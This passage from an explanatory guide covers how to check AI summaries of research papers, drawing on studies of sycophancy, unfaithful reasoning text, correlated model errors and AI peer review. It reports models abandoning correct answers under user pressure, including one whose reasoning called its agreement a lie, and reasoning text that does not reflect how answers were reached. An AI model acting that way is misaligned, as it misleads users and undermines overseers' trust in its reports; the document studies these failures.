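By the same figures, a changed answer proves little. Of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B would correct about 147 wrong answers and abandon about 90 right ones, so about 62 per cent of the changes would be corrections. A model that corrected and abandoned answers at the same rates but started with 90 per cent right would correct 43 wrong answers and abandon 122 right ones, so only about a quarter of its changes would be corrections. Stronger models presumably have better rates than these small ones, but a reader who doesn't know a model's rates can't tell how likely a changed answer is to be a correction.

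A reader can get a rough idea by asking questions with known answers and objecting to right and wrong replies in the same words. "I don't think that's right. Please work it through again" is a reasonable objection because it asks for reasoning without suggesting an answer. If the model has made no mistakes, the reader can paste in a right answer and a wrong one as a colleague's work and object to each. This test is weaker because the model didn't produce either answer.

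| Right answers | Wrong answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Corrected | The model checks its work when challenged |
| Kept | Kept | The model is stubborn, or can't find the mistake |
| Abandoned | Changed | The model gives way to any objection |
| Abandoned | Kept | The objections do more harm than good |

Two or three answers of each kind can reveal a model that always gives way, but not a difference between rates of, say, 10 and 20 per cent. It also helps to look for new working in the reply. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems in which two counters change over several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15 per cent of its replies when nobody objected, and in 70 to 91 per cent under four of the six polite objections. At least 84 per cent of the replies with working reached the right answer. When a user stated the opposite opinion, Claude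 Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98 per cent of the replies that showed no working, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

Including the working in an answer can also lead a model to defend a mistake. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet's earlier answers with full derivations. An objection then made the model only 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer, compared with 17 to 32 points when the earlier answer gave just the result. But when the derivation contained a planted error, Sonnet corrected it in only 57 per cent of replies in one version of the test and 38 per cent in the other.

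Firmness by itself is no better a sign of understanding than flexibility. In tests on images, *Geometric Parrots* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false statements less than any other model but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 was about as firm but accepted substantially more corrections. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study of 619 chemistry tasks in which AI agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of tasks and used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26 per cent of the time.

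Some mistakes can't be corrected by asking again. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) followed 81 trivia questions that a small Qwen model had answered wrongly twice. Asking again corrected two of the answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, but that shows only that the model can copy it. These results look much worse than Lee's, perhaps because Lee's models could reason their way to one of four options, whereas reasoning can't recover a forgotten name. Questions about an attached paper are probably closer to Lee's, since the model can use the paper's text to answer them.

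When the model has missed something in the paper, quoting the passage is better than insisting. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small models a relevant note after a wrong answer. The models corrected 54 to 64 per cent of their errors on average when the note was labelled as a reference, and 40 to 56 per cent when the same text began with "I think". After quoting the passage, the reader should ask another question that depends on it.

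### Long conversations

Models can also do worse over a long conversation even when nobody objects. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the task came in pieces, and models that took a wrong turn usually didn't recover.

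Models in 2026 still do worse in multi-turn conversations, but the size of the decline varies a good deal. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found drops of up to about 30 per cent when the user changed the request partway through. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that retrieve documents and found that at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to misunderstandings about what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. A reader who attaches the whole paper and asks complete questions avoids much of that difficulty, and will probably see a smaller decline than these figures suggest.

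A model's own earlier replies are another cause. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so luck may account for some of the improvements.

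When answers begin to contradict each other, it makes sense to start a new conversation, though Tran's trivia questions show that this won't remove every error.

### Whether people can follow reasoning text

Reading a model's reasoning text seems to be a more direct way to judge its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones.

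Two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 easy school maths problems. The researchers split the reasoning text into sentences and chose some as targets. For each target, they deleted one earlier sentence, left the others in place and had the model write the target again. The model always output its most likely next token, so only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as having influenced the target if the rating was 2 or less and as having had no influence if it was 8 or more, and they left out the cases in between.

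Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. They saw the reasoning text up to the target and had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change the target if deleted. A hint showed how the target would begin without that sentence. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent. People with a scientific background did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

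Agreement among participants wasn't a reliable guide either. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, and that answer was right on 10 of the 25 (40 per cent). The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have begun to say what it should find first instead of writing the target sentence. The earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem is a natural choice, but it is wrong.

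The example also shows a limitation of the test. The model could still read the length of a sprint in the problem, so deleting a sentence that repeated it made no difference. The remark about breaking the problem down changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its argument or answer. The sentence just before the target, which readers might expect to matter most, was never one of the options. Results also differed by model, at 38 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent for Qwen3. The experiment is good evidence that people can't guess what makes a model write its next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misjudge why it gave an answer.

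### Whether the text reflects the computation

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model's explanation can differ from its computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it explained how it had done an addition. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes several experiments that raise doubt about whether reasoning text is faithful.

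In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning texts with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. According to MIT's course notes, the group made the replacements in the training data, and models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps. These texts therefore can't have been a record of valid reasoning, although the answers were often right.

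Researchers at New York University reported in 2024 that strings of dots could replace readable reasoning text. According to MIT's notes, models given these "filler tokens" solved tasks that they failed when they had to answer immediately. The dots contain no argument, so the benefit presumably comes from the extra passes through the model's layers.

A third group, at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. According to Quanta Magazine, removing half of the steps barely lowered performance. But a step that has little effect on the answer can still be part of a valid argument, for example if it repeats part of the question or checks an earlier result.

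These experiments show that reasoning text can be unfaithful, but its content can still affect the answer. In Wang and Zhu's experiments, forcing a model to answer after a tenth of its reasoning text halved its accuracy. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed any explicit statement of the answer from one model's reasoning text, then copied the text into other models. On medical calculations, the models then agreed with each other up to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent without shared text. Some of them agreed on wrong answers, so the text's content influenced the result.

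### The dispute over AI reasoning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that researchers know that reasoning text improves results, that it isn't necessarily faithful, and that much of it can be removed. She worries that a model may be "right for the wrong reasons", because people then have less reason to trust it on problems where nobody can check the answer.

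Kambhampati thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, reasoning text adds words to the context window that make a good answer more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. The words may be related to the problem, but they don't have to describe a method. In a lecture reported by Science News, he compared the text to a phone call in which a fitness trainer tells someone to do ten crunches, and the person makes sounds of effort and then says they have finished.

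Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. A well-known Apple paper found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the paper was wrong and that its results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Bubeck says it reasoned as a person would.

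Bubeck makes a good case about the models' ability. Results from small or old models are a poor guide to what the leading ones can do, and Kambhampati himself doesn't deny that the models work. "Approximate retrieval" also seems a strained description of a solution that nobody had found before. But Apple's paper was mainly about whether models could solve puzzles, and a model can solve a problem without faithfully explaining how. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that the usual training gives models an incentive to write faithful text. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could help settle the question by letting outsiders test the full reasoning text of their best models, but they don't publish it. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

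### An argument to check or a report to confirm

A reader can treat a model's written reasoning as an argument and check it line by line. If every step follows and the premises match the paper, the conclusion is sound, even if the model reached it in some other way. Within weeks of OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, four mathematicians used techniques from it to disprove a related conjecture, according to MIT's notes. They didn't need to know how the model had found the solution.

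Readers need separate evidence before treating the written reasoning as a report of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can look for that evidence by deleting steps from the reasoning or examining the model's internal activity. Most readers can only test whether the model's answers are consistent with its written reasoning. Suppose the model writes that groups of two and four are safe because of the overlap rule. The reader can start a new conversation and ask about groups of two and three. If the model also calls those safe, the overlap rule probably didn't decide the first answer. If it calls them unsafe and gives the right reason, the written reasoning may be faithful, though another method could have produced the same answers.

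Tang and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly said that stoplights detect cars by their metal, but by the twelfth turn had agreed with the user that they use weight sensors in the road. Its reasoning text described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the correction was missing from the reply. Among the models whose reasoning text the researchers could read, that text still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the cases they analysed where a model gave in to the user. They conclude that the models choose to please the user, which assumes that the reasoning text faithfully reports a decision. The text proves only that the correct information was in the context window when the model wrote its reply. This is still useful to a reader, because a reply that contradicts its own reasoning text needs checking.

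Commercial products often show a summary of the model's written reasoning instead of the original text. The summary can contain a sound argument, but it is even weaker evidence than the original of what the model did, because rewriting can remove false starts and fill gaps.

### Sound answers with clumsy reasoning

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a sound answer because the reasoning text is clumsy. Here is an example, written for illustration, about the question of the crashed leader and follower:

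> The leader and one other node are down, so 3 are up. Writes need 2, so can they continue? They also need a leader, and electing a new one takes 4 nodes. Or is a majority of 3 enough? No, that's the rule for ordinary Paxos. With only 3 nodes up, writes can't continue until one comes back.

In this text, the model considers the familiar majority rule and correctly rejects it, and its conclusion follows. Its first answer is wrong and its repeated changes of direction may look like guessing, but a polished paragraph about quorums might include none of this reasoning.

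Nobody seems to have measured how often readers reject sound answers for this reason. The nearest evidence comes from Pal and colleagues, who asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning text about medical calculations. The raters found GPT-OSS-20B's text less clear and harder to follow than DAPO-Qwen-32B's, though the two models were about equally accurate, at 43 and 41 per cent. When Pal and colleagues gave the texts to five models, including the two that wrote them, average accuracy was also nearly the same, at 39 per cent with the less clear text and 38 per cent with the clearer one. The raters judged only how understandable the text was, so they may not have thought the answers were wrong.

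False starts in the reasoning matter only if the final answer depends on them. The reader can copy out the lines the answer does depend on, here that three computers are running and that changing the leader requires four, and check them against the paper.

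## Deciding how far to rely on the summary

How much checking a summary needs depends on what the reader plans to do with it. Someone deciding whether to open a paper loses little if the summary is wrong, but an engineer who relies on it to set group sizes could lose data.

### Matching the check to the use

| Use | Checks that are usually enough | When to read the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to read | Confirm that the model had the full text, and look for the paper's departure | When it sounds relevant, or the summary is too vague to tell |
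| Citing a result | Compare the cited claim with the passage behind it | When the citation depends on the method as well as the result |
| Building on a method | Follow-up questions, then a small trial | Always, at least the parts that the new work depends on |
| Reviewing a paper | None | Always |
| Acting on a medical or safety claim | None | Always, together with other evidence and a qualified person's advice |

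If a summary leaves out what is new in a paper, the reader may skip the paper and never discover the mistake, whereas a reader who opens an oversold paper will probably notice within minutes. An engineer who wants smaller write groups might pass over *Flexible Paxos* because a summary makes it sound like ordinary Paxos. So it is worth glancing at the abstract before rejecting a paper as too familiar.

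For a citation, only the cited claim has to be right, so the reader can limit the claim-by-claim check to that claim and its limitations. It hardly matters whether the model understood the paper. If the claim is about causes, the reader also has to check whether the study's methods support it.

MIT's course notes tell students that a summary is sometimes enough, and that the skill is knowing which papers they will build on. Someone who builds on a method will meet cases that the summary doesn't cover. Good answers to follow-up questions justify using the model as a guide while reading the paper, but not skipping it.

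Reviewers have to find a paper's mistakes, and an accurate summary repeats them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had for reviewers in 2026. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review, but not for judging the paper. Under both, the conference expected reviewers to read the entire main text.

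For a medical decision, even a perfect summary of one trial isn't enough, because other trials may have found something different. A systematic review is a better starting point, but it's best to read the review itself, because the AI products that Jung and colleagues tested often contradicted the published reviews.

### Recomputing, rerunning and asking an expert

Some checks don't depend on the model's account of its own work. The simplest is to redo a calculation. For example, delay in the *Flexible Paxos* experiment fell from 42 to 37 milliseconds, a reduction of 12 per cent, so a summary that gave the reduction as a third would be wrong.

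A short program can also check every case in a small system. Five computers allow ten write groups of two and five leader groups of four, which makes 50 combinations, and the two groups share a computer in all of them. With leader groups of three, there are 100 combinations, and in ten of them the groups share no computer. The check confirms that groups of two and four always overlap in this system, but the reader still needs the paper's proof to know that overlap is enough to protect a write.

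Some results are easy to check even though they were hard to find. MIT's notes describe a four-prompt chat that produced a counterexample to a conjecture about network flows that had been open since 1999. The counterexample consists of eight routings on seven nodes, so a reader can check it in an afternoon.

Running a paper's code tests the paper as well as the summary. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents rerun experiments from papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, only 34 had more than two claims that the agents could reproduce, and eight had more than 80 per cent of their claims reproduced. Missing data or the agents' own mistakes could explain some of the failures, so a successful run is more informative than a failed one.

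A domain expert can notice problems that no calculation reveals, such as an unrealistic assumption. But an expert who reads only the summary may fill in its gaps without noticing, so it is better to show them the relevant passage and ask a specific question. A general "looks fine" is weak evidence even from someone who has read the paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

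### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a precise computer language. A person or a model first translates the theorem and its proof into Lean's language. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, but someone still has to confirm that that statement matches the theorem in the paper.

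Suppose a model translates *Flexible Paxos* into Lean and proves that no finished write is lost if every write group overlaps with every leader group and any two write groups overlap. The theorem is true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. But the paper shows that the second condition is unnecessary. Write groups of two out of five computers don't satisfy that condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the design the engineer wants to use.

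*FaithSieve* (2026) points out that a formal statement can also omit an assumption, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the formal version leaves out this requirement.

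Qiu and colleagues also tested whether models can spot such differences. They collected 197 examples from 18 Lean projects, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7 per cent of them correctly. Answering "no match" every time would have scored 56 per cent. A related model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the official answers, and a person decided the cases it was unsure about, so errors that the two models share may have raised the score. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematical texts into Lean, uses models only to sort statements for review, and a human expert makes the final decision on each match.

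A person may need to read only a small part of a formal proof. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of a famously difficult theorem about Fourier series, which represent functions as sums of waves. The project has about 35,600 lines of code, but the main statements and the definitions they need are in a single 170-line file. A reader who trusts Lean and its standard library has to check only that file.

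Becker and colleagues also derived the simpler classical theorem from their more general one, which is some evidence that they stated the general one correctly. For *Flexible Paxos*, the derived result should be something ordinary Paxos doesn't allow, because the flawed theorem with the extra condition would still imply the majority rule. It wouldn't imply that groups of two and four are safe.

### Why a second model's agreement proves little

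Agreement between summaries from two companies' models is limited evidence that they are right, because the models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

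Random choice is a low standard for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Good models will also agree on a "wrong" answer that is right when the official answer is mistaken. But tempting mistakes are the ones a reader hopes a second opinion will catch.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and their wrong choices random, an answer they agree on is right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose instead that the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. An answer they agree on is then right only 92 per cent of the time. Agreement still helps, but the error rate among agreed answers is about four times as high.

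Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the answers right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by three models. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

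Summaries of *Flexible Paxos* from two different models could easily contain the same error, describing the majority rule of ordinary Paxos instead of the paper's weaker requirement. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A disagreement is more useful, because it shows the reader which passage to check in the paper.

Asking a second model to grade the summary has other problems. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that models' verdicts on summaries, and their explanations, changed with labels and with cues such as length and a confident tone. The models did better when they had to collect quotations from the source first and then score the summaries using only those quotations. A reader can similarly ask the second model for passages in the paper that conflict with the summary, then read those passages and ignore the model's verdict.

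### AI in peer review

In peer review, experts examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Peer review is a useful test of models because reviewers have to find weaknesses the paper doesn't mention, and other people can check what they find.

Models can find real errors in technical papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and numbers that contradict each other. In papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, it flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025.

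The researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83 per cent. Most were minor, but the researchers considered 86 serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader. One error invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. The researchers also planted 90 errors in copies of papers that team members had co-written, and the checker found 60 per cent of them. All 60 papers in the first test already had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, so the checker may be less precise on an ordinary paper.

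*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a paper into sections and spends more computation on the harder ones. Authors could use it before submitting to ICML 2026. In a survey of 733 of them, 31 per cent reported that they had run new experiments because of it. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4 per cent reported that it had found substantial gaps in the theory, which took more than an hour to fix, according to the conference's own account, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues.

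These reports come from authors who chose to use the tool and answer the survey, so they probably overstate how often it would help. The two accounts also give different satisfaction figures. The research paper reports that 90.7 per cent found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the conference's account gives 73.3 per cent of 869 responses. About a third of the 733 authors did not rate the feedback as mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, who organise another conference, ICLR, warn in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that the tool may flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

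The AAAI conference commissioned AI reviews for less than $1 per paper, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), and survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

But AI tools for vetting papers can be misled, as Ananya (2026) reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Science News). In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that changing a paper's style could raise its scores from AI reviewers without improving the science. AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Human scores were better than AI scores at predicting which papers the conference accepted, though this is partly circular because human reviewers' scores influence acceptance.

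In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) edited nearly 150 papers to break their reasoning, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. The edits had no significant effect on the reviews that automatic systems wrote. Those systems are older than the checkers from Bianchi's team and Google, which may explain the difference in results. The task may also matter, since a model asked for a general review isn't told to check each step.

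ICML ran a randomised experiment with two reviewing policies, one that banned language models and one that let reviewers use them to understand papers but not to judge them. It found almost no difference between the two, with about 27 per cent of papers accepted under each. However, 22.5 per cent of surveyed reviewers under the ban had used a model anyway. The result is mildly reassuring about using models to understand a paper, but it doesn't show whether models should write reviews.

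The evidence supports using a model to look for specific errors that a person then checks. It gives much less support for relying on a model's overall assessment of a paper.

### What finding an error shows

A model can summarise a false theorem accurately by copying it. To find the mistake, it has to compare the claim with what follows from the assumptions, and the paper doesn't supply the answer. In one of Jayaram and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a false claim in a mathematics paper when queried once. Google's tool, which uses the same model with much more computation, constructed a counterexample. A counterexample is much better evidence than a summary that a model has followed an argument, and a mathematician can check it.

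Some errors take much less understanding to find. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found that a paper gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table, which only requires comparing two numbers. In another paper, it corrected the size of a dataset from memory. It also flagged a paper's use of the letter Z for a list of probabilities. The paper had defined Z clearly, but researchers usually use that letter for something else, so the checker probably relied on convention instead of the paper's definition.

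To check for this ability, a reader can adapt the altered-copy test by changing a number the model *can* work out. In the *Flexible Paxos* example with ten computers and write groups of three, the reader could change the leader group from eight to seven wherever it appears and ask the model to find and explain any errors. Three plus seven is ten, so the two groups might not overlap, and a new leader could miss a write.

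The model's explanation of the planted error matters because the model may have spotted the error only by remembering the published number. Asking the same question about an unaltered copy in a separate conversation also helps, since a model asked for errors may invent some. Missing the planted error is weaker evidence than finding and explaining it, because even the GPT-5 checker missed 40 per cent of planted errors.

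### A budget for 100 summaries

As an invented example, suppose a reader has 100 summaries, ten of which contain an error that matters, and a 20-minute check catches 70 per cent of such errors. Checking all the summaries takes about 33 hours, catches seven errors and misses three. Each error caught takes about 4.8 hours of checking, so checking everything saves time only if an undetected error would waste more than that on average.

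Reading all the papers is a third option. If it takes two hours per paper and catches 95 per cent of the errors, it costs 200 hours and leaves an average of half an error. The table shows the total cost in hours, including the cost of the errors that remain:

| Cost of each remaining error | No checks | 20-minute checks | Reading every paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | **5** | 35 | 200 |
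| 20 hours | 200 | **93** | 210 |
| 200 hours | 2,000 | 633 | **300** |

Opening an irrelevant paper might waste half an hour, and building a prototype on a misunderstanding might waste 20 hours. With these numbers, reading every paper takes the least time overall once an error wastes more than about 67 hours. Hours aren't a sensible measure of harm to a patient, so medical and safety claims need the full paper and other evidence regardless of the results in the table.

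Most collections contain summaries that serve different purposes, so the reader can save time by checking only the important ones. If 20 of the 100 summaries will support decisions, checking those takes less than seven hours. A second model can also help the reader choose which to check. Suppose it flags 30 summaries, which include six of the ten errors. Checking those 30 takes ten hours and catches about four of the six, or one for every 2.4 hours of work. The remaining four of the ten errors are in summaries the second model didn't flag, so the absence of a flag can't replace a check.

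The error rate is the hardest number to know. Finding no errors in 20 randomly chosen summaries wouldn't prove much. If 10 per cent of the summaries had an error and the reader caught 70 per cent of those errors, the reader would still find none about 23 per cent of the time.

Repeating the same check probably won't catch many of the three remaining errors, because whatever hid them the first time is likely to hide them again. A different kind of check has a better chance, so someone who has already compared a summary with the paper might run the code or recompute the main figure.
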